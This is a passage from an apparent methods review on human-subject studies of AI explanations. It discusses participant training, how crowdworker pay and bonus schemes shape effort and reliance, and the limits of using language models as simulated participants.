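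Extensive training can produce a benefit that ordinary users will never get. Someone refused a loan may see a single explanation, with no examples or feedback. We would learn little about how much explanations help that person from a study whose participants first work through 20 loan applications and learn the model's decision on each. Long training can also make a method look worse than it is in everyday use, if the group without explanations has enough time to learn how the model decides.

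The right amount of training depends on the intended user. A radiologist who will read thousands of scans with a system can reasonably spend an hour learning to interpret its heatmaps, and a study that allows only two minutes would not test the method fairly. When the intended users are professionals, researchers should usually recruit people who already know the domain and teach them only the interface and the explanation format. Teaching lay participants a small part of the domain can also work, as when computer science students learned to tell male from female butterflies, but they learn only what the researchers thought to include.

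If it is unclear how much training users will get, researchers can measure accuracy at several points, as Colin and colleagues did, and report the explanation effect at each. This takes little extra effort because the same participants provide all the measurements. Researchers might find, for example, that a method has no effect after five examples but raises accuracy by 10 points after fifteen. A hospital could then decide whether the extra training is worth the staff's time.

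## Pay and bonuses

Training helps only participants who make the effort to use it, and most crowdworkers take part for the money. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies, the latest from 2023, in which crowdworkers made decisions with an AI's help. Of these, 83 mentioned base pay, 52 mentioned a bonus and 8 did not mention payment at all. Only 12 discussed how payment might have affected the results.

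Researchers rarely explained the amounts they chose. A few cited a minimum wage or the platform's recommended rate, and some ran a pilot to see how long the task took. Those who gave a reason for a bonus usually said it was meant to make participants care about the decision as a real user would. Whether a bonus does this depends on its size and what it rewards.

### How bonuses work

The first five examples below come from studies in the review. The last is a simple payment rule based on the Brier score, which at least one of the studies used.

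| Type of bonus | Example | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Per correct answer | 5 cents for each correctly labelled review | Every correct answer equally |
| Threshold | $5 for accuracy above 65% | Getting past the threshold |
| Reward and penalty | 5 cents for a correct prediction, minus 2 cents for a wrong one | Every correct answer, by 7 cents over a wrong one |
| Lottery | $1 if one prediction, picked at random, is correct | Every correct answer equally, on average |
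| Completion | 25 cents for finishing a survey | Finishing |
| Brier score | $1 × (1 − Brier score) | Accurate and honest probabilities |

In a study with 20 predictions, the $1 lottery pays an average of 5 cents per correct answer, the same as the first scheme. A lottery whose outcome doesn't depend on the answers gives people no reason to try.

Paying a bonus only above a score threshold motivates participants unevenly. Suppose a study has 20 questions and pays $5 to anyone who gets at least 14 right. If an explanation raises a participant's accuracy from 65% to 75%, the chance of earning the bonus rises from 42% to 79%, which is worth about $1.85. The same 10-point improvement is worth only 26 cents to someone who starts at 40%, and 11 cents to someone who starts at 85%. If the study instead paid 25 cents per correct answer, the improvement would be worth 50 cents to all three. A threshold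 could therefore make an explanation seem to work best for participants of medium ability, only because they have the most reason to read it.

#### Paying for honest probabilities

Some studies ask participants how likely something is, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for such forecasts in 1950:

*Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²*

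The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Suppose a participant believes that a borrower has a 70% chance of repaying, and the researchers pay $1 × (1 − Brier score):

| Stated probability | Payment if the borrower repays | Payment if the borrower defaults | Average payment the participant expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 cents | 75 cents | 75 cents |
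| 70% | 91 cents | 51 cents | 79 cents |
| 100% | $1 | Nothing | 70 cents |

Honesty pays best whatever the participant believes. If the true belief is *p* and the stated probability is *q*, the expected payment in dollars is

*1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²*

Only the last term depends on what the participant says, and it is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

Paying a bonus only above a threshold can reward participants for exaggerating their confidence. If a study pays $1 to anyone who gave at least an 80% probability to what happened, a participant who believes an outcome is 70% likely earns nothing by saying so, but earns an average of 70 cents by saying 80%.

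A practical weakness of the Brier score is that small errors barely reduce the bonus. Someone who believes 70% but says 60% loses an average of 1 cent, so people have little reason to think hard about the difference. They also need to know that reporting their true beliefs earns them the most on average. In one study in the review, the researchers explained this in a tutorial and then tested whether participants had understood it.

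### When reading an explanation does not pay

A bonus for accuracy can be too small to justify reading an explanation. Suppose a study pays 5 cents per correct answer and an explanation raises accuracy by 10 percentage points. Reading it is then worth half a cent. If it takes ten seconds to read and the participant could earn $12 an hour elsewhere, the time costs 3.3 cents. A participant who wants to earn as much as possible should skip it. In general, reading pays only if

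*bonus × gain in accuracy > hourly wage × reading time*

| Bonus per correct answer | Value of a 10-point gain | Longest reading time that pays at $12 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 0.1 cents | 0.3 seconds |
| 5 cents | 0.5 cents | 1.5 seconds |
| 10 cents | 1 cent | 3 seconds |
| 50 cents | 5 cents | 15 seconds |

The bonus would have to be above 33 cents per answer to make it worth a participant's time to spend ten seconds reading an explanation. If researchers pay much less and find that an explanation has no effect, the result may be due to the low bonus rather than the explanation. Excluding people who fail attention checks does not solve this, because someone can read every question carefully and still ignore the explanations.

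Few people make this calculation explicitly, and many try hard because they are conscientious, enjoy the task or worry that the researcher will reject their work. For example, the quiz enthusiasts in Feng and Boyd-Graber's experiment answered far more questions than they had to, even though they weren't paid per question. An explanation can also save time if checking it is quicker than doing the task from scratch.

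#### Bird pictures for cash, coffee or course credit

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024), participants identified the species in 12 bird pictures, saw an AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. Some also saw highlighted image regions, similar pictures, or both. The 95 MTurk workers received $1.20 plus 5 cents for each correct final answer. The other 179 participants, about two thirds of the sample, were people recruited on campus and psychology students. They received a coffee voucher or course credit, with no bonus for correct answers.

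Explanations did not improve the accuracy of the final answers, which was 66.9% without them and between 63.4% and 65.5% with them. By the calculation above, the MTurk workers had little financial reason to spend more than a second or two on each explanation, and the other participants had none.

But low effort cannot easily explain all the results. If participants had ignored the explanations, they would have behaved the same with or without them. When the AI wrongly contradicted a correct first answer, people without explanations kept their answer about 89% of the time, compared with 79% for those who saw similar pictures and 73% for those who saw both kinds of explanation. Participants evidently looked at the pictures, though they may have looked only long enough to be convinced.

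Casolin and colleagues' main results combine all three groups of participants. Random assignment keeps the comparison between explanations fair, but a benefit among people paid for accuracy could be missed in the average. Reporting the results separately for MTurk workers and students would give a rough indication of whether there was such a benefit, although the groups differ in more than pay.

#### Why people might follow a worse AI

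Similar reasoning applies to the decision to accept an AI's answer. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider someone who knows exactly how accurate they and the AI are. This person earns most by accepting the AI's answer whenever

*AI's accuracy ≥ own accuracy − cost of effort ÷ (reward for a correct answer + penalty for a wrong one)*

Suppose a participant earns 6 pence for a correct answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and would give up 1 penny to avoid the effort of working out an answer. If they would be right 80% of the time on their own, they should accept the answers of any AI that is at least 63% accurate. If the reward were 60 pence, the AI would have to be at least 78% accurate. Overreliance can therefore be a sensible response to low pay, even for someone who fully understands the AI's weaknesses.

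### Experiments that varied the stakes

The most relevant experiment on bonus size is in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). The researchers asked 114 people on Prolific to find the exit of large mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Each person earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, with the order assigned at random. Half the participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, while the other half also saw its path through the maze, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

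People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when they could earn a bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent. They also accepted fewer when they saw the path, which made the AI's mistakes easier to check. This second effect was more than twice as large in the researchers' statistical models (2.47 compared with 0.93).

The researchers did not report whether the bonus changed the effect of the path, which is the main question for anyone testing an explanation. A higher bonus could strengthen the effect by leading more people to look at the path, or weaken it by leading people without the path to solve the maze themselves.

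Explanations can also reduce overreliance without a bonus. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 170 people worked on equally large mazes for a flat $4. Showing the path reduced overreliance there too, although it made no clear difference in smaller mazes, which were easier to solve unaided. In another experiment, a written list of directions worked less well than a path drawn on the maze. The team argues that people use an explanation when it saves enough effort, so making explanations quicker to check may be an alternative to paying more.

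They also measured what this convenience was worth by offering participants a choice between higher pay and an easier task. For medium-sized mazes, participants valued the drawn path at about 1.9 cents more than the written directions, or about six seconds of work at the study's base pay of $12 an hour.

#### Bonuses with little or no effect

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found no significant effect of a bonus in a much larger randomised experiment. The 1,994 MTurk workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their date again, then saw a model's prediction and could revise their own. Everyone received $1.50, and some also received a bonus of 10 cents per correct final answer, up to $4.

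The bonus did not significantly change how often people agreed with the model, how often they switched to its answer, how much they said they trusted it, or how much the model's stated accuracy influenced them. Yin and colleagues included the bonus partly to rule out the objection that people had not tried hard enough. They caution that much higher stakes, such as those in a doctor's life-or-death decisions, could still have an effect.

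The tasks may explain why the results differ from those with mazes. Anyone patient enough can trace a path and see whether it reaches the exit, but no amount of time spent studying profiles can make someone sure whether two strangers will want another date. A bonus can make participants try harder, but it improves their decisions only on tasks where effort helps. The teams also used different measures, since one looked at how often participants agreed with a model and the other at whether they caught its mistakes.

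*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared two pilot studies in which people answered exam questions alone or with a chatbot. The first pilot had 100 participants and no bonus, while the second had 60 and paid 10 cents per correct answer. On mathematics questions, accuracy was higher with the bonus in 19 of 27 comparisons, but only by about 3 points overall.

This is weak evidence, because the pilots ran one after the other and the researchers did not randomly assign people to them. If the bonus had no effect and the 27 comparisons were independent, there would be about a 2.6% chance that at least 19 favoured it. But the same people contributed to several comparisons, so the true chance is higher.

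The researchers also worried that a bonus would tempt people to look up answers, but they found little sign of this. In 63 of the 66 cases where someone corrected a wrong answer after using the study's chatbot, the new answer matched the chatbot's. This check does not cover answers people gave before using the chatbot, where outside help would be harder to spot.

#### Changing what the bonus rewards

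Holstein and colleagues changed what they paid participants for, rather than paying them more. They randomly assigned 180 people to three payment schemes for identifying objects in 30 distorted pictures. Participants could accept an AI's answer or work out their own, and they had five minutes for the whole task. They could earn at most £1.80 under any scheme.

| Scheme | Any correct answer | Extra for a correct answer worked out independently |
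|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6 pence | Nothing |
| Fixed bonus | 3 pence | 3 pence on every picture |
| Targeted bonus | 3 pence | 6 pence on pictures where the AI had low confidence |

The targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved performance. The fixed bonus paid people to work alone even on pictures where the AI was more likely to be right, so some gave up accuracy to earn the extra money.

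All participants could see the AI's confidence, but the targeted bonus may have made them pay more attention to it. The experiment did not vary explanations, so we don't know whether such a bonus would make explanations more useful. The results show that a bonus that seems sensible can make decisions worse.

### Matching the stakes to real use

One objection to large bonuses is that they create motivation that real users lack. For example, viewers aren't paid to check why a streaming service recommended a film. An explanation that works only when people earn 50 cents for checking it would probably fail with ordinary viewers, and a study with a small bonus or none would better predict that failure.

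For professional users, however, low pay can be less realistic than higher pay. In the fraud experiments, approving a fraudulent $100 purchase cost the merchant $300. If spending ten seconds on an explanation reduced the chance of that mistake by one percentage point, it would save the merchant $3 on average, far more than ten seconds of an analyst's time is worth. A crowdworker who earns 5 cents per correct answer has much less reason to spend that time on the explanation.

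High stakes do not guarantee that professionals will read explanations either. An analyst has a queue of other purchases to review, and the merchant bears the loss from any mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians said they had no time for explanations of predictions about individual patients. A study should therefore match how much the intended users gain from being right, relative to the time they can spare. To imitate a hospital that gives doctors 30 seconds per case, researchers could offer a large bonus and set a strict time limit.

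If researchers don't know how motivated users will be, they can randomly assign both the explanation and the size of the bonus. An explanation that helps only with the larger bonus may still be valuable to people with a strong reason to check the AI. If it helps with neither bonus, low effort is a less likely reason for its failure. As with comparisons of experts and novices, testing whether the explanation's effect differs between the two bonuses requires about four times as many people as testing a single effect of the same size.

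A cheaper option is to show each explanation for ten seconds before participants can answer, so that skipping it saves no time. This tests whether people can benefit from the explanation, but not whether they would choose to read it.

#### Designing the payment

Kaur and colleagues recommend five steps:

1. Decide what the payment should achieve, including fair treatment of participants.
2. Set a fair base pay, using minimum wages, platform guidance, past studies and a pilot.
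3. Choose the size and type of any bonus, how to measure performance, and how to turn the measurement into money.
4. Ask participants whether the pay felt fair and motivated them.
5. Consider how the payment may have affected the results, and report this.

Kaur and colleagues applied the steps to a study in which people planned trips with an AI and earned 20 pence per correct answer. They decided against paying more for correct answers when the AI was wrong, which would have discouraged people from following it blindly. The study was meant to measure how people naturally rely on AI, and the bonus would have paid them to behave in a particular way. The same problem could arise in a test of explanations, because if a bonus makes everyone check the AI carefully, the study may no longer show whether explanations encourage people to do so.

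### Fair pay and honest promises

Base pay should be fair even without a bonus. Casolin and colleagues gave students course credit for 15 minutes of participation and paid MTurk workers $1.20 plus a bonus for correct answers. If the workers also took 15 minutes, their base pay came to $4.80 an hour. Even with all 12 answers correct, they would have earned $7.20 an hour, just under the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

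Flat fees can also be unfair between groups. A $4 fee for 20 minutes is $12 an hour, but if explanations add five minutes, the people who read them earn only $9.60. They may hurry as a result, which would make the explanations look less useful. Researchers can avoid much of this by timing the slowest condition in a pilot and basing everyone's pay on that time.

Large penalties may also make people leave the study or feel pressure to put speed ahead of their own well-being. For this reason, Kaur and colleagues advise against punitive penalties and excessively high bonuses.

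Some researchers have also misled participants about bonuses. In one study in the review, researchers told participants that at least the top half would receive $2 for thorough work, then paid everyone the $2. Nobody lost money, but the promise implied a competition that did not exist. Participants who discover this may take such promises less seriously in later studies, which would weaken the incentive. Researchers who want to pay everyone equally can say so at the start and accept that the payment will not reward accuracy.

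Even a real bonus can influence participants only if they understand it. Only 5 of the 97 studies discussed how the researchers had told participants about payment. A short question before the task, such as how much a participant would earn for 15 correct answers out of 20, would show whether participants understood the incentive as the paper describes it.

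## Language models in place of participants

Even with modest pay, a study that compares many explanations quickly becomes expensive, so a growing number of researchers replace the participants with language models. An LLM simulator receives a model's input, with or without an explanation, and predicts the model's output, as people do in a simulation task.

Language models can cost far less than human participants. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to test explanations of text classifiers in 24,560 experimental settings for about $7. If people were paid $12 an hour and took five minutes to make the 20 predictions in each setting, the same work would cost about $24,600.

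In *ConSim*, the simulator first reads a description of the task, sometimes with a general explanation of the classifier. It then sees examples of the classifier's outputs, sometimes with explanations. Finally, it predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts without seeing explanations for them, because those could give away the answers.

Simulators also avoid carry-over from one test to the next, because each prompt can start afresh. Researchers can therefore test a simulator on the same item with and without the explanation, and other teams can rerun the same prompts. However, *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) notes that simulated answers depend on a prompt's wording, the order of the options and the response format.

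### People and two language models on the same task

Hong and Roth tested people and language models on yes/no questions that require background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They collected answers from three language models, with either step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought) or a justification written after the answer. They altered each question in seven ways. Language models wrote three of the versions, and the other four followed set patterns, such as changing "all" to "some" or reversing a condition.

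Hong and Roth used gpt-3.5-turbo as a weaker judge and GPT-4.1 as a stronger one. In the first phase, each judge saw the original question, the model's answer and an altered question, and predicted the answer to the altered question. In the second phase, it also saw the explanation. Chain-of-thought explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by an average of 30.2 percentage points and the stronger judge's by 14.9. Justifications raised the weaker judge's accuracy by 31.5 points and the stronger judge's by 15.6.

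The human study used GPT-4's explanations for 50 questions, each with seven altered versions. The 28 participants were student volunteers, most of whom used language models frequently. Their predictions were 61.4% accurate without explanations and only 63.4% accurate with them. With 700 predictions in each phase, the margin of error on that gain is about 5 points even if every prediction is independent. Practice may also have contributed, since the phase with explanations always came second.

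Participants' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some explanations were persuasive without being useful. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a plausible detail leading people away from a correct prediction.

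#### Different rules for people and judges

People had to choose yes or no, but the judges could decline to guess, and declining counted as a wrong answer. The table averages the published results for GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations over the seven kinds of altered question. The last row shows the results if the judges had guessed on the questions they declined and got half of them right.

| | Weaker judge, without → with explanation | Stronger judge, without → with explanation |
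|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 52% → 85% | 64% → 81% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 84% → 86% | 84% → 86% |
| Accuracy, declined questions counted as wrong | 44% → 74% | 54% → 70% |
| Accuracy, half of declined questions counted as right | 68% → 81% | 72% → 79% |

Explanations mainly led the judges to attempt more questions. The adjustment reduces the gains from 30 and 16 points to about 13 and 7. Both are still well above the 2-point gain for people, although the judges answered many more questions than the human study covered.

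Choosing a judge raises the same problem as choosing between novices and experts. The weaker judge starts lower and gains more, and not only because it has more room to improve. On the adjusted figures, the weaker judge achieves about 42% of its largest possible gain when given explanations, and the stronger judge achieves 26%. A team could therefore report a much larger explanation effect just by picking a weaker judge. On the original scores, both judges gained slightly more from justifications than from chains of thought, so the choice of judge changed the size of the gain but not which type of explanation helped more.

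The weaker judge's predictions matched people's 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. For the stronger judge, the published results average about 57% in both phases. This is poor agreement for a task with two options, because people who are right 61% of the time and a judge that is right 75% of the time would agree on about 56% of questions even if their mistakes were unrelated. The stronger judge matched people no more closely than the weaker one did, even though it matched the model more closely.

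### How simulators bypass explanations

A simulator may predict well without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (September 2026), two of whom had also worked on *ConSim*, tested this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* with four open-weight language models on six text-classification datasets. Some prompts contained only the task description and the class names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs.

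The researchers chose texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A simulator that always gave the true label would score 50%, but simulators scored above 70% on several datasets when given only the class names. A simulator must match at least 40% of the classifier's errors to score 70%, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. This is probably because the same texts are hard for both language models and classifiers. Including wrong outputs, as Hase and Bansal did with students, does not fully prevent this shortcut.

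Explanations changed the predictions very little. For three of the four simulators, concept-based explanations generally added one to three points over matching prompts without them. Highlighted words and written rationales added less or nothing. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with most explanations.

The content of the explanation sometimes made no difference either. In one test, the simulator had to predict which biographies the classifier would label as dentists, physicians or surgeons. One method associated "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another gave only "Scholarship", "Professor" and similar words as evidence against "dentist", but both methods scored 71.2%.

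The simulators failed most clearly on film reviews. Given only the class names, every simulator produced the true label for more than 90% of reviews, but whatever the prompt, the simulators matched the classifier on only 45% to 53%. They were labelling the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. Explicitly asking for the classifier's answer generally lowered scores across the datasets.

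Poché and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove that simulators did not use the explanations, because the explanations may have contained little useful information. Explanations helped most for classes that were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, which is consistent with simulators relying on prior knowledge when the task is easy.

#### Hiding the class names

*ConSim* tried to block this shortcut by replacing class names with labels such as "Class_0". The later study shows that an explanation can then score well just by revealing what the labels mean. The researchers added a deliberately useless explanation that named the predicted class, for example by associating "Class_0" with "surgeon". It scored 2.2 points higher than the best real method and 13.8 points higher than no explanation. When the class names were visible, it scored only 0.2 points higher than no explanation.

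Poché and colleagues recommend several precautions:

- include more of the classifier's errors, which show how it differs from a simulator that simply solves the task
- include an explanation that only reveals the label, to check whether the test rewards it
- use several simulators, report each one's results and favour the more capable ones
- repeat the test with enough different samples, and report the size of effects as well as their significance
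- choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator cannot solve from prior knowledge

The study's simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. A stronger model might more closely follow the instruction to simulate, but it would also be better at solving the task itself. The study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether people would have used the explanations that barely affected the simulators.

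### The case for simulators

Mayne and colleagues found more encouraging results with 7,000 pairs of original and altered cases, mostly about health, business and ethics. Explanations from 18 language models raised the average accuracy of five LLM simulators by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the largest possible gain.

They also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more than the replacements in all five model families, which suggests that they contain some information specific to that model, beyond what any sensible text about the case would provide. But the replacements still produced about nine tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit did not depend on which model wrote the explanation.

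*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found a similar pattern with 1,204 pairs of questions about short passages. Chains of thought raised the simulator's exact-match accuracy by 18 to 24 points. One model's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Therefore, much of the benefit probably came from information about the passage.

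This study also compared formats. Naming the most influential sentence added 10 to 17 points, but naming the most influential word added almost nothing. A second simulator, DeepSeek-R1, also did best with chains of thought, followed by sentences. Agreement between the simulators is useful, but they may share tendencies that people lack.

| Study | Main result with simulators | Comparison with people |
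|---|---|---|
| *ConSim* | Consistent rankings of explanation methods | Cites an earlier study that found a high correlation |
| Hong and Roth | Large gains, especially for the weaker judge | 28 students, with a small and uncertain gain |
| Mayne and colleagues | Gains for all 18 models | No human predictors in the main experiments |
| *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* | Largest gains from chains of thought | None; names agreement with people as an open question |

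These results are good evidence that explanations contain information a language model can use, but they don't show whether a person can find and apply it. The only direct comparison in the table gives little reason to assume that a person can.

### What agreement with people would have to show

High average agreement is not enough to replace a group of participants. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, set out two conditions for using simulated answers as a direct substitute. The simulator must not have seen the test material in training, and its errors must not distort the comparison that researchers care about. For explanations,

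*error in the simulated effect = simulator's error with the explanation − simulator's error without it*

In Hong and Roth's adjusted figures, the weaker judge was about 7 points more accurate than people when neither had explanations and 18 points more accurate when both did, so it overstated the effect of explanations by about 11 points. A simulator that was 18 points too accurate in both conditions would match people less closely overall but would give the right effect.

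Validation also has to include explanations that do not help people. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 psychology and management experiments, in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A simulator like that would look accurate if researchers tested it only on explanations known to work.

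Before replacing participants, a team should therefore show that the simulator:

- gives nearly the same explanation effect as people on the same items, under the same rules about guessing
- ranks several explanations in the same order as people do, including a placebo
- still does both with new explanations and models that played no part in choosing the simulator or its prompt

A claim that the simulated and human explanation effects are "nearly the same" needs a limit set in advance, such as 5 percentage points, and the whole confidence interval for the difference should fall within it. At around 65% accuracy, estimating the human effect to within 5 points takes about 700 independent answers per condition, and to within 2 points about 4,400. Collecting this much human data is worthwhile only if the simulator then works for many later studies.

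#### Combining people and simulators

A less demanding option is to keep some participants and use them to correct the simulator:

*corrected effect = simulator's effect on all items + (people's effect − simulator's effect on the shared items)*

Suppose a simulator shows a gain of 15 points on 1,000 items. On a random sample of 100 of these items, the simulator shows a gain of 14 points and people show a gain of 4. The corrected estimate is 15 + (4 − 14) = 5 points. The correction removes the simulator's average bias, but it is only as precise as the human data.

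Adding simulated responses to human ones has so far only modestly reduced the number of human responses a study needs. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated moral decisions to 10,000 human ones gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. Simulators would have to predict people's responses much better for this method to replace most of a sample.

#### Why a match with crowdworkers is not a match with experts

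A simulator that closely matches one group of participants can be wrong about another. Suppose an explanation lowers crowdworkers' accuracy by 4 points and raises experts' accuracy by 8. A simulator that closely matches the crowdworkers would be wrong about the effect on experts by about 12 points. Similarly, a simulator that missed the same errors in Kannada digits as Ford and Keane's participants would be a good substitute for them but not for Kannada readers.

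Telling the simulator to answer as a radiologist does not solve this. Hullman and colleagues cite evidence that simulated members of a group can resemble outsiders' ideas of that group more than they resemble its actual members. A simulator may also have more medical knowledge than a crowdworker and still make different mistakes from a radiologist. Researchers can only check this by comparing the simulator with radiologists, so they would still have to recruit some.

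Studies that compare language models with human participants often recruit people who are easy to reach. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) compared LLM judges with 38 people, mainly researchers and students. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) used 30 people and found that GPT-4o did not simulate them accurately. Even if a model closely matched the people in such studies, that would reveal little about whether it could stand in for doctors or fraud analysts.

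Simulators are easier to justify for preparing a human study. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants' written reasoning to check whether a question is ambiguous before people answer it. A team with 20 explanation formats could also use several simulators to choose five for a study with radiologists. It should add one or two formats that the simulators ranked low, in case radiologists find them useful.
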